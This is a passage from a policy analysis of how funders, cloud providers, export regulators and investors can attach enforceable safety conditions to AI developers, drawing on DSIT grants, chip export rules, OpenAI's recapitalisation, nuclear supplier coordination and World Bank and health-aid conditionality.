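Britain attaches much more detailed conditions when it pays for safety research. The Alignment Project funds work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard contract from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), divides the grant into monthly instalments linked to deliverables. Recipients normally pay first and claim the money back with evidence.

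The department reviews progress every month and can require a recipient to submit a plan to fix problems. Its auditors have access to the recipient's records, premises and staff for up to seven years after the grant ends. After a default, the department can suspend payments, reduce the grant, end it or demand repayment within 30 days. If the problem can be fixed, the recipient first gets a reasonable opportunity to fix it.

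The listed defaults include fraud, misleading information and poor progress, but none concerns how a recipient tests or secures the AI systems it experiments on. Still, the contract includes a schedule, someone to judge performance and a graduated response to failure, all of which are missing from Musk's account of the SpaceX deal. An official could make a safety evaluation one of the deliverables and withhold an instalment until it was complete. But the department can also end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice, so a recipient that meets every condition can still lose the rest of its grant.

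### Security conditions on chip exports

The American government pays far more attention to security when it approves exports of advanced chips. In October 2024 the Commerce Department opened its validated end-user programme to foreign data centres, so that approved companies could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. To qualify, a data centre had to disclose its customers, describe its physical and computer security, and accept on-site reviews by American officials. A committee from several government departments decided on applications. Some conditions continued after approval, and the government could later withdraw the status.

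The AI Diffusion Framework, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, limited how many advanced chips most countries could import but exempted close allies. Companies that wanted to build large data centres abroad could apply for a more generous status if they met security standards based on those for sensitive federal cloud services. The framework also introduced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and required that these weights be stored securely. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

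Most of these duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Companies may have improved their security in anticipation, but the government never tested whether the conditions changed companies' behavior.

The administration turned to individual deals, especially in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them in its announcement. G42 had already accepted obligations in 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it and the two companies signed an assurance agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft said the agreement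 covered the safe and responsible development of AI as well as security. In both cases, outsiders have to rely largely on the parties' descriptions of the terms.

The newest export rule, the November 2026 licence requirement, focuses on whether a data centre serves companies from China and other restricted countries. The Commerce Department enforces it, and those who break export rules can face fines, loss of export privileges and, for wilful violations, prison.

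How much export conditions improve safety depends on the danger. Protecting weights from theft is itself a safety practice, because a thief can remove the safeguards and the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Preventing chip diversion also makes every other compute condition easier to enforce, since a developer with smuggled chips has no provider to cut it off. But a data centre can be secure and keep accurate records while a customer uses it to train a model that nobody has tested. Export conditions mostly control who gets a dangerous capability, and leave the developer to decide whether to create and release it.

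### The terms behind OpenAI's recapitalisation

The attorneys general of Delaware and California dealt directly with OpenAI's release decisions. OpenAI began as a charity registered in Delaware and based in California, so both could challenge any restructuring that misused its charitable assets. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Under a March 2025 financing agreement, a round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese investor SoftBank could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

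Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Under the terms, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require extra precautions and stop a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

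The first check therefore comes from inside OpenAI. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. When the deal closed, every other director of the foundation was also a director of the company, so the same people could feel commercial pressure in one meeting and have to ignore it in the next. The attorneys general are a second check and could go to court if OpenAI broke its commitments.

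These terms are stronger than Microsoft and OpenAI's former joint safety board, because they state what the committee can do and public officials back them. But the attorneys general had the most leverage before they consented. They cannot now make the investors take their money back, and a lawsuit would be slow compared with a model release. If OpenAI releases a model on schedule, the public also cannot tell how carefully the committee examined it unless OpenAI or an official discloses the review.

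### Certifying whole countries

The conditions described so far apply to one developer or data centre at a time. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose applying them to countries instead. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify the countries that met them. Each country would license, inspect or otherwise supervise its own developers, and the organization would check that each country's regulation worked.

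Under a proposal by Trager and colleagues, certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries, making certification a condition for access to compute. The proposal is modelled on international bodies that assess how countries regulate aviation, shipping and money laundering. Suppliers of nuclear technology have long set comparable conditions.

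This approach would solve two problems with private contracts. A developer could not escape a safety condition by moving to a more lenient cloud company in the same country, because national law would bind every cloud company there. Developers also would not have to show their unreleased models to foreign inspectors or to a provider that competes with them, because a domestic regulator would do the detailed inspection.

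But certifying whole countries would deny chips to careful laboratories in uncertified countries, and would let reckless laboratories in certified countries keep their supply until the national regulator acted. Governments could also meet the formal requirements by passing the necessary laws, then give the regulator too few staff to enforce them. The international body would have to check how regulators behave as well as what their rules are, and be willing to withdraw a certificate from a powerful member.

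The United States would be the hardest case. Its companies design most of the advanced chips, so an export ban would achieve little without US participation. President Trump's June 2026 order disclaims any authority to license AI models. If the international standards required licensing, the United States would not currently qualify to receive chips under the scheme.

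## Checking whether the provider has leverage

Even a clear, diligently checked safety condition can change nothing if the recipient can easily get chips or money elsewhere. A recipient's outside option is the best supply it could get without this provider. The provider's leverage is how much worse off the recipient would be with that option. The size of a contract is a poor guide to leverage, because a developer that spends $1 billion a year with one cloud company may lose only a few million dollars by leaving if a rival has similar chips ready at a similar price.

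### The compliance test

Whether a self-interested recipient complies depends on four quantities:

- V, what the recipient loses if access ends
- p, the chance that the provider detects a breach
- q, the chance that the provider punishes a detected breach by withdrawing
- C, the cost of complying, including whatever compliance displaces

The recipient complies if:

p × q × V ≥ C

An invented start-up rents chips on condition that it tests every new model for dangerous capabilities. Losing the chips would cost it $300 million. The provider has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a skipped test and, if it discovers one, a 40 per cent chance of cutting the start-up off. Skipping the tests therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.4 × $300 million = $60 million. Testing costs $40 million, including the delays to other work, so the start-up tests its models.

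If a rival supplier opens a data centre nearby and V falls to $50 million, the expected loss from skipping the tests drops to $10 million. The start-up still signs the contract, because it remains $50 million better off with these chips than with the rival's, but it doesn't run the tests. Better checks would be unlikely to change that, because the provider would need p × q to reach 0.8, for example by catching about nine breaches in ten and punishing about nine in ten of those it catches.

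Paper compliance makes the test harder to pass. If V is again $300 million, and the start-up can spend $5 million on impressive reports that cut the chance of detection from 50 to 10 per cent, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.4 × $300 million = $12 million. Its total cost is then $17 million, well below the $40 million for real testing. A designer should therefore estimate p as the chance that the provider detects non-compliance despite good paperwork. The chance that it notices missing paperwork is usually much higher, and using that figure would make a weak condition look strong.

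Unfair punishment also weakens the incentive to comply. If a start-up that ran its tests still has a 10 per cent chance of being cut off by the provider, compliance reduces its risk of losing the chips only from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. That reduction is worth $30 million, but compliance costs $40 million, so the start-up is better off not complying. A vague clause like the one Musk described for Anthropic carries this risk of unfair punishment.

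### Reputation, shared values and repeated dealing

The test leaves out several reasons why a recipient might comply even when the provider has little leverage, such as reputation. If customers would hear about a breach and take their business elsewhere, the recipient loses money whether or not the provider acts. In the example with the rival supplier, losing $60 million in other business when the breach is detected would be just enough to restore compliance, since 0.5 × (0.4 × $50 million + $60 million) = $40 million. Reputation has this effect only if somebody makes the breach public.

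A recipient may also share the provider's values and want to run the tests anyway. The condition then adds little burden but barely changes what the recipient does, and a provider that sees good behaviour may wrongly credit the contract.

If a recipient hopes to renew, V should include the value of later contracts as well as the rest of the current one. A provider that deals with many recipients has a reason to punish the first breach, because if it forgives that breach, the other recipients will lower their own estimates of q.

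Nobody can measure p and q precisely before a contract starts. The test is still useful with rough ranges, because it shows which of the four quantities would have to change for the condition to work.

### What happens when a rival lender asks for less

The World Bank has long lent to governments on condition that they change their policies, for example by cutting budget deficits or privatising state companies. China lends to many of the same governments and generally doesn't demand such reforms. *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez, 2017) examines whether this competition affected the Bank's terms, using data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013.

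The study (working-paper version, Hernandez 2015) related the average number of conditions on a country's World Bank projects in a given year to how much aid China and other donors had promised the country the year before. The model controlled for lasting differences between countries, changes common to all countries in a year, and factors such as debt and growth. More Chinese aid was associated with fewer World Bank conditions. Aid from established Western donors and Japan was not, and after 2000 French and British aid was associated with more conditions. Hernandez's explanation is that China bids for projects the Bank also wants to finance, while the established donors, which help run the Bank, rarely bid against it.

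The direction of the effect of Chinese aid is easier to trust than its size. Hernandez reports 16 per cent fewer conditions for each log point of extra aid, or each time aid is multiplied by about 2.7. The working paper's conclusion and the published abstract give 15 per cent for each percentage point, which would be a far stronger effect. The conversion to percentages is also doubtful. The working paper calls the underlying estimate of about −0.15 a marginal effect, which in this kind of model usually means a change in the number of conditions. On that reading, nearly tripling Chinese aid removes only about 0.15 of a condition from a loan that typically has between 10 and 20. The same conversion to percentages implies that a 1 per cent rise in French aid produces 219 per cent more conditions, which is hard to believe.

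Other limits also weaken the evidence for the direction of the effect. The Chinese effect loses statistical significance in one version of the model, and it disappears for countries that also receive typical amounts of aid from Kuwait. The figures for Chinese aid come from media reports. Hernandez expected richer borrowers to bargain hardest, but the Chinese effect appears only in low-income countries. Later studies disagree about whether Chinese aid loosens the Bank's conditions. The study also gives every condition the same weight and doesn't measure whether governments complied.

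Countries can refuse conditional funding when they have another source of money, as Angola and Egypt did. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank offered to help it rebuild if the government became more transparent and stopped using oil as collateral for short-term loans. China offered a $2 billion loan backed by oil and repayable over 17 years. Angola took China's loan and refused the reform programme. After its 2011 revolution, Egypt turned down an agreed $3 billion loan from the IMF and the World Bank and accepted a $1 billion grant without conditions from Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

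The Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, scaled back a Chinese deal to stay eligible for debt relief. In 2008 it negotiated a $9.2 billion minerals-for-infrastructure deal with Chinese companies, but signing would have disqualified it from large-scale relief from the World Bank, the IMF and established donors. The government cut the loan to $3 billion and dropped the mining collateral. China was a real alternative here too, but it could not replace the debt relief. A provider therefore keeps its leverage against a generous rival if it supplies something the rival does not.

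### Why providers keep paying

Even a provider with a large V may be unwilling to use it. Svensson (2003) studies this problem in foreign aid in *Why conditional aid does not work*. According to Hernandez, Svensson examined around 200 World Bank reform programmes and found that the Bank's decisions to pay out did not depend on whether the borrower had carried out the reforms. In the compliance test, q was close to zero, so a rational government could take the loan and ignore the condition.

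Donors have little reason to withhold aid from a country that fails to reform, partly because they promise money to each country in advance. They have a budget to spend and no obvious other use for that country's share. Svensson proposed committing aid to a group of countries instead and dividing it according to their relative performance. The donor could then give the money it withheld from one country to another that had done better, so it would have a reason to carry out its threat.

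Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, adds that the people who pay for aid and the people it should help live in different countries and vote for different governments. Taxpayers don't see the results and beneficiaries cannot vote out the donor government, so nobody holds officials to account for those results. Compute contracts have a similar gap. If a cloud company overlooks a skipped safety test, the people the model might harm are not parties to the contract and will probably never learn that the test was skipped.

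AI providers can also have more to lose from withdrawal than an aid agency does. SpaceX reportedly gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic. The opinion article *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (Lee, 2026) describes how Microsoft reportedly invested in OpenAI largely through credits for its own cloud service, then booked OpenAI's use of them as revenue. Lee argues that if OpenAI's growth stalled, Microsoft would lose a main source of cloud growth and its share price would suffer. Cutting OpenAI off could have the same effect, so a provider may have little leverage even over a customer that looks dependent on it.

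Other companies would also have reason to object. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet* reports that about $200 billion in contracts depends on Anthropic increasing its revenue. A supplier that withdrew a large block of compute would endanger Anthropic's payments to the other suppliers, who might press it to relent or offer Anthropic replacement capacity themselves.

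Withdrawing compute costs the provider less when chips are scarce, because it can quickly rent the capacity to somebody else. A cloud company could go further and copy Svensson's proposal by reserving a pool of chips for several developers and giving more of them to those with better safety records. Each chip it took from one developer would then already have another buyer.

### Suppliers that act together

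If every supplier sets the same condition, a recipient cannot avoid it by switching suppliers. Exporters of nuclear technology have tried this approach for half a century. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for their exports.

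At first the Nuclear Suppliers Group required international inspection only of the exported items and the material they produced. A buyer could accept inspection of an imported reactor and still build weapons at another site. In 1992 the members adopted the full-scope safeguards rule, which requires any country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state to accept inspection of all its nuclear material before it can buy reactors or fuel.

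The rule made it much harder for India to import uranium and reactors, but India kept its weapons and tested more of them in 1998. The supplies were valuable, but complying would have meant giving up its nuclear arsenal. Argentina and Brazil did accept full inspection, but they signed their agreement in December 1991, before the group adopted the rule. By then, the United States and some other exporters already demanded such inspections on their own. Coordination therefore most clearly succeeded in denying supplies to countries that refused, while the evidence that it persuaded countries to comply is weaker.

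The group's rules are not legally binding, and members found ways around them. In 2001 Russia shipped reactor fuel to India over the objections of most other members, claiming that an exception for safety emergencies applied. In September 2008 the group exempted India after heavy lobbying by the United States, which wanted closer relations. In return India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to testing. The exemption let India import fuel and reactors while keeping its weapons programme. China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which had no exemption, and argued that an older agreement covered them.

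India won its exemption because the most powerful supplier valued its relationship with India more than the rule. AI suppliers would be similarly tempted to exempt their largest customers, which are also likely to train the most capable models. Private cloud companies that agreed on common safety terms might also face scrutiny from competition authorities, so a government would probably need to set or approve the terms.

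### Shortage, substitutes and take-or-pay contracts

At the end of 2026, the market for chips favours providers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of publications by an organisation that studies trends in AI, reports that demand for AI chips continued to outstrip supply in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic says it has always had more customer demand than compute. Infobae reports that Anthropic also warns investors of a significant risk to training and offering its models if it cannot secure enough compute.

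Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of V. In the second quarter of 2026, the company earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. At that average rate, losing $100 million of compute that it could not replace would reduce its revenue by $208 million and its spending by $100 million, a net loss of about $108 million. The real loss could be quite different, because less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending goes on serving customers. It could protect its revenue by taking chips from research and accepting slower progress on its next model.

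Anthropic has several suppliers, which reduces the damage any one of them can do. It has also begun to lease chips directly and place them in data centres that partners run for it. IBTimes UK says this strategy separates its commitments for buildings from those for hardware. But a second supplier is an outside option only if it has capacity to spare. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit for short-term compute. If a large supplier left on 90 days' notice, Anthropic could then wait 9 to 15 months for replacement capacity bought on its usual schedule. V is therefore highest just after a withdrawal and falls as new capacity arrives.

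Before signing a take-or-pay contract, which sets fixed minimum payments, the provider can ask for a safety condition and refuse the deal without one. After signing, it has promised capacity for years and can hardly threaten to withdraw it unless the contract lists unsafe conduct as a reason. If Amazon suspended Anthropic without such a clause, the suspension might itself be a serious breach that released Anthropic from its minimum payments.

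Where a safety clause exists, its force depends on what happens to those payments after a cutoff. Suppose the hypothetical start-up still owes $100 million when the provider cuts it off. If the cutoff cancels the debt, V stays at $300 million, and the provider gives up $100 million by enforcing the condition. If the start-up must keep paying, V rises to $400 million, and enforcement costs the provider nothing. But the provider could then collect the $100 million and also rent the same chips to somebody else, so it would have a reason to claim a breach that never happened. A contract could remove that reason by crediting the start-up with whatever the provider earns from the new customer.

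### Who has leverage over capital

Lenders and investors have leverage only if developers struggle to raise money elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined this using Anthropic's data-centre programme. Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the programme in November 2025, but Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme. The paper concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If so, a lender that insisted on a safety condition would probably have lost the business to another.

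The companies that guaranteed the debt had a stronger position. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover shortfalls on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unguaranteed $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost about $660 million more a year. The unguaranteed lenders get a higher rate partly because they are repaid last, so Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on what the guarantee is worth to investors. But nobody knows whether investors would have lent the full amount at any acceptable rate without Broadcom's guarantee.

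Broadcom could have asked for safety commitments before giving its guarantee. Now it could lose up to a reported $29 billion if Anthropic defaults, so it has a strong incentive to keep the chips running. The lenders also depend on Anthropic's lease payments. They are releasing the money in about 16 stages as the hardware arrives, so in principle they could withhold later stages, but that would weaken the company whose payments they need.

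The Information, by contrast, calls capital rather than compute the primary bottleneck, in its introduction to a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that must raise large sums to build data centres. Both views could be right for different borrowers. A company without backing from a company like Google or Broadcom may find money scarce, and its investors could then demand more of it.

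Investors are losing leverage over Anthropic. It raised about $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Amazon's remaining $5 billion tranches are small by comparison, and a safety condition on one of them now would have to be undemanding enough that Anthropic would rather comply than go without the money.

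## Choosing what to require

Even a provider with plenty of leverage can choose a requirement that doesn't improve safety. A safety condition can require the recipient to commit resources, follow a procedure, pass a test or achieve a result. The table applies each kind to a cloud company that rents chips to a start-up training language models.

| Requirement | Example | What the cloud company can observe | How the start-up could comply on paper |
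|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Spend 10 per cent of the rented compute on safety research | Total chip-hours, but not their purpose | Relabel product work as safety research |
| Procedures | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Whether the documents exist and arrive on time | Write generous exceptions into the framework and define "incident" narrowly |
| Tests or standards | Reach a set security level, or test each model for dangerous capabilities | Scores and certificates, which it can trust more if an outsider produces them | Make little effort to draw out the model's abilities, so that it looks harmless |
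| Results | Have no serious incident | Incidents that become public | Conceal an incident or blame a customer |

Relabelling is a particular problem for requirements to spend a share of resources on safety, and for voluntary pledges such as OpenAI's in 2023 to devote a fifth of its compute to safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, so even an honest start-up could count much of its ordinary work as safety research.

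If the provider imposes a useless resource requirement or procedure, the start-up wastes compute or staff time but keeps its access, and the public is no safer. With a poor test, the start-up can lose its chips even though its model is safe, or a dangerous model can pass and harm the public.

A results requirement puts more of the risk on the start-up, which chooses its own precautions and loses access to its chips if they fail. Some lenders similarly link a loan's interest rate to environmental targets. A results requirement is attractive to a cloud company that knows little about AI safety, because the company doesn't need to know which precautions work. But the start-up can lose no more than its business, so if an incident causes $10 billion of damage, other people will bear most of the cost.

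### Why results alone fail for rare disasters

Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident each year, independently of the others. The chance that ten developers all get through five years without one is:

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 61 per cent

If a safety condition halves the yearly risk, the chance becomes:

0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 78 per cent

A clean record is therefore likely whether or not the condition works. If someone initially thought the condition was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing, five clean years should raise their estimate of the chance that it worked from 50 per cent to 0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.61), or about 56 per cent. With only one developer, the estimate would rise to about 51 per cent.

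Collecting enough data to settle the question would take too long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 per cent, ten developers would need about 30 years without an incident, and they would have replaced their models many times by then. A single incident is also weak evidence that the condition failed. Even if the condition halves the risk, the chance of at least one incident in five years is still 22 per cent, so a provider could easily punish a careful developer for bad luck.

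A results requirement also gives the start-up little reason to be careful. In the earlier example, losing its chips would cost the start-up $300 million, and testing would cost $40 million. If testing halves the yearly risk, it lowers the chance of an incident during a five-year contract from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent. That reduction is worth only about $7 million to the start-up, even if the provider discovers every incident and always withdraws the chips, so a self-interested start-up would skip the tests.

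Smaller failures, such as minor security breaches, happen more often and would provide more data. But the provider would learn about most of them from the start-up, which would have a reason not to report them if each one carried a penalty. So to guard against rare disasters, the provider also needs to require something it can check before anything goes wrong.

### Governments that copy the form of a reform

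Procedures are an obvious thing to require, and aid donors have decades of experience requiring them. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) ask why billions of dollars spent on improving public administration in poor countries have achieved so little. They distinguish an institution's form (what it looks like) from its function (what it does). A government can copy the laws and agencies of an admired country while its police and teachers work much as before.

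The paper calls this "isomorphic mimicry". The term comes from biology, where mimicry gives the mimic an evolutionary advantage (Public Finance Focus, *Development*, 2012). Governments benefit from mimicry too. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock argue in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (2012) that governments have less reason to try to improve when they receive money and legitimacy without having to show improvement. They also think donors prefer to measure their success by money spent, reforms adopted and procedures followed, according to Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps*. Governments and donors can then both report progress even though the service hasn't improved.

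Donors can make matters worse by giving a new agency overly complex tasks too soon. Pritchett and colleagues call this "premature load bearing" and argue that it undermines local learning and political support for the reform. A cloud company could make the same mistake by requiring a ten-person start-up to adopt the safety framework of a developer with thousands of staff. The start-up could quickly copy the document but wouldn't have enough people to staff the risk committee it requires.

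International governance scores show that many states have little administrative capability and are improving very slowly. The evidence that mimicry causes this stagnation is weaker, because war or lack of money could also explain it. ODI, a British think tank, objects that successful reforms nearly always include some copying, and that nobody quite knows why some copiers succeed and others fail. A copied safety framework therefore does not prove bad faith. The provider should look for a decision that the framework changed, such as a delayed release.

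Pritchett and colleagues accept copying where a problem has a universal technical solution, such as a vaccine, but not where a service depends on many individual judgements, as in education. By the same reasoning, a provider could require every developer to encrypt its stored model weights, because encryption works much the same way everywhere. A copied rule would be less useful for deciding whether an ambiguous test result should delay a release.

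### Good plans and weak follow-up at the World Bank

The World Bank attaches procedures to its loans to prevent the projects it finances from harming people or the environment. Before the Bank approves a loan for a dam, for example, the borrower may have to assess the damage to wildlife and plan how to resettle the people who would lose their homes. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010) examined how these safeguards worked in projects approved from the 1999 to 2008 financial years.

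The evaluators rated the environmental assessments, resettlement plans and similar documents satisfactory in over 90 per cent of the projects they reviewed, but the Bank supervised more than a third of projects inadequately. Its completion reports contained no information on safeguard performance for a fifth of the highest-risk projects and half of those in the next category. The evaluators could confirm that borrowers had reduced the harm in only two-thirds of their sample. The evidence did not establish whether borrowers had done so in the other third.

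The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group still concluded that the safeguards had helped to avoid or reduce large-scale harm. This is plausible because the Bank supervised four-fifths of the highest-risk projects well. The evaluators relied on project files, field studies, surveys and interviews, and had no comparison group of projects without safeguards, so the size of the effect is unknown. Borrowers spent about 3 per cent of a project's total cost on compliance, so the safeguards did not need to prevent much damage to be worthwhile.

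For AI, the review suggests that a provider could receive an excellent safety framework from a developer before providing compute and still not know a year later whether the developer follows it. But the Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints from people affected by projects, traced most safeguard violations to unresolved problems in project design, such as poor risk assessment or too little consultation. A provider that accepted a weak plan and relied on later checks could expect similar violations.

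### Paying clinics for results

Health donors instead paid for results. Since the late 2000s, they and governments have put more than $2.5 billion into performance-based financing, which pays clinics in low-income countries according to the quantity and quality of the services they provide. In Nigeria, a clinic might receive $12 for each birth it handles and $0.80 for each child it fully vaccinates. Births and vaccinations are common enough to count, so these schemes are a fairer test of paying for results than schemes meant to prevent rare disasters.

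*Improving Effective Coverage in Health* (de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the schemes for the World Bank. It compared performance-based financing with direct facility financing, which gives clinics money without tying it to results. Data from Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe showed that both approaches often improved on the existing system. Performance-based financing led to more births in clinics than direct financing did, but had no clear advantage for the other services.

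The performance terms added little in the Nigerian trial. *Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care* (Khanna, Loevinsohn and colleagues, 2021) reports that 52 districts were randomly assigned to either decentralized financing or performance-based payments. Clinics with performance terms received twice as much money as the others and could pay part of it to staff as bonuses. After three years, the share of births in clinics had risen by 10 percentage points more in their districts than in the others. They did no better on the other main measures, and their gains in vaccination may have been smaller.

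The clinics without performance terms still had to report on their work, involve community leaders in managing the money, and accept quarterly visits from supervisors with a quality checklist. The trial is therefore evidence for money combined with supervision, not for money without conditions.

The performance terms added so little partly because many clinics lacked the means to do better. *Reviewing the evidence on health financing for effective coverage* (de Walque and Kandpal, 2022) reports on how far antenatal care in five African countries fell short of World Health Organization guidelines. Less than a third of the shortfall came from health workers who had the knowledge and equipment to provide the care but didn't. Most of the rest came from missing equipment, drugs and training, and a bonus cannot make a nurse use a test kit that the clinic doesn't have. Checking the claimed results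 was also expensive, at up to a third of administrative costs by one estimate the paper cites.

Newer evidence from Tanzania is more favourable. Loha, Somville and colleagues (2026), in *Does dosage matter?*, followed 150 clinics for four years. All joined a simple national financing scheme, and those in eight of the 14 districts also joined a performance-based scheme that paid about twice as much. The additional scheme improved 36 of the 71 outcomes measured and worsened one.

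But the researchers did not assign the districts at random, and they could not separate the effect of the incentives from that of the extra money. They suspect the money mattered more. The gains fit that explanation, since the scheme improved 14 of the 24 outcomes it rewarded directly and 22 of the 47 others.

A provider should find out whether a recipient lacks the will or the means to be safer. A start-up with two security engineers may benefit more from free security tools than from a threat to withdraw its chips. A large developer that has the staff to test a model but releases it early to beat a rival lacks the will. De Walque and Kandpal acknowledge that performance pay may work where resources are adequate and lack of effort is the main obstacle. Large AI developers fit that description better than rural clinics do, so incentives may work better with them than they did in the health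 studies.

Even then, the provider must choose carefully what to reward, because payments can draw effort away from unrewarded tasks and encourage unnecessary work. De Walque and colleagues found limited evidence that performance pay leads clinics to give patients treatment they don't need. A developer that earned extra compute for every completed safety test would similarly have a reason to run many easy ones.

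### Flexible or fixed requirements

Any of these requirements can be written as a broad principle or a detailed rule. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that governments start mostly with broad principles for frontier AI, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, while regulators and outside parties closely watch how developers comply. The recommendation is based on four assumptions: the risks are changing quickly, many safety practices are still new, developers are best placed to invent better ones, and regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

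A principle can remain useful after technical change makes a rule obsolete. If a contract requires tests only for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer that finds a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold without having to test it. A principle also suits recipients of different sizes, because a start-up and a large developer can meet it in different ways. Fixed rules can encourage recipients to do only what the rules require.

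A principle is hard to check and easy to renegotiate, and it lets a provider be as lenient or as strict as suits its commercial interests. If the contract instead gives an outside evaluator two weeks with each new model before release, both sides can tell whether the developer has complied. To waive the rule, they would have to change the contract or openly ignore it. The case for principles in *From Principles to Rules* also depends on expert oversight, which a government can build but an investor or a small cloud company may never have.

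The World Bank Group has tried both approaches. The Bank's safeguards set detailed requirements, whereas the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the group that finances private companies, switched from them in 2006 to eight Performance Standards that were more flexible. IFC clients took on more responsibility for monitoring themselves, and the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that they became more committed to the standards. But IFC's own supervision did not improve, and it was inadequate for more than a quarter of projects. Clients assessed their own performance each year, and nobody independent checked their reports.

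In 2010 it was too early to compare the environmental and social outcomes of the two approaches. The evaluators warned that the flexible one would be riskier unless IFC strengthened supervision, disclosure and independent checks. They had also seen flexibility cause problems at the Bank itself, which let some borrowers submit a general policy framework instead of a specific risk assessment. Those projects performed worse because follow-up was weak, although many were made up of many smaller ones and would have been harder to supervise under any rules.

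The Bank nevertheless moved towards flexibility in 2016, when it approved a new framework that set ten standards for borrowers and emphasised adapting as projects develop. Its board expected evidence of better outcomes to come later. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementing the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework* (2025) sets out a plan to assess how well the framework protects people and the environment.

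A compute contract can combine the two approaches by fixing the parts that the provider or recipient would be tempted to renegotiate and leaving the technical content open. It could specify who tests each model, how long they get, what access they have and what happens if the model fails. An outside body would choose the tests and update them every year, with a shorter list for small developers. The recipient would need protection against open-ended demands, so the contract could also require six months' notice of any new test or limit the yearly cost.

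## Choosing when the condition applies and how much is at stake

A cloud company that requires a start-up to test its models for dangerous capabilities also has to decide when the requirement applies and what the start-up loses by ignoring it. The company can check the start-up's record before renting out chips, release the chips in batches as the start-up completes its tests, charge more after a skipped test, or keep a right to intervene after a breach. Lenders and aid agencies have tried all four designs.

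### Screening before access

Screening is an entry condition. The provider reviews what applicants have already done and supplies only those that pass. This is easy to enforce because refusing a new customer breaks no contract, but it can make a provider's customers look safer without making any developer safer. Suppose ten start-ups apply for chips and six of them already test their models. If the provider admits only those six, it can truthfully report that all its customers test, even though it has changed nobody's conduct. Screening changes conduct only if at least one of the other four starts testing to get in. Even if none does, screening has some value because it keeps chips away from four careless developers, provided they cannot rent them elsewhere.

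The World Bank's experience suggests that choosing well matters more than adding conditions. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) examines the Bank's reform loans completed between 1980 and 1995. An evaluation department independent of the Bank's management judged whether each reform met its objectives, and found that 36 per cent failed. Those judgements are subjective, but they fit the economic data. From the start of a programme to three years after its end, inflation fell by about 33 percentage points more in successful programmes than in failed ones.

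Dollar and Svensson had nearly complete data on 182 of the loans:

| | 117 successes | 65 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Government came to power by election | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Conditions in the loan | 45 | 44 |
| Size of the loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Weeks of Bank staff time on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Weeks of Bank staff time on supervision | 69 | 101 |

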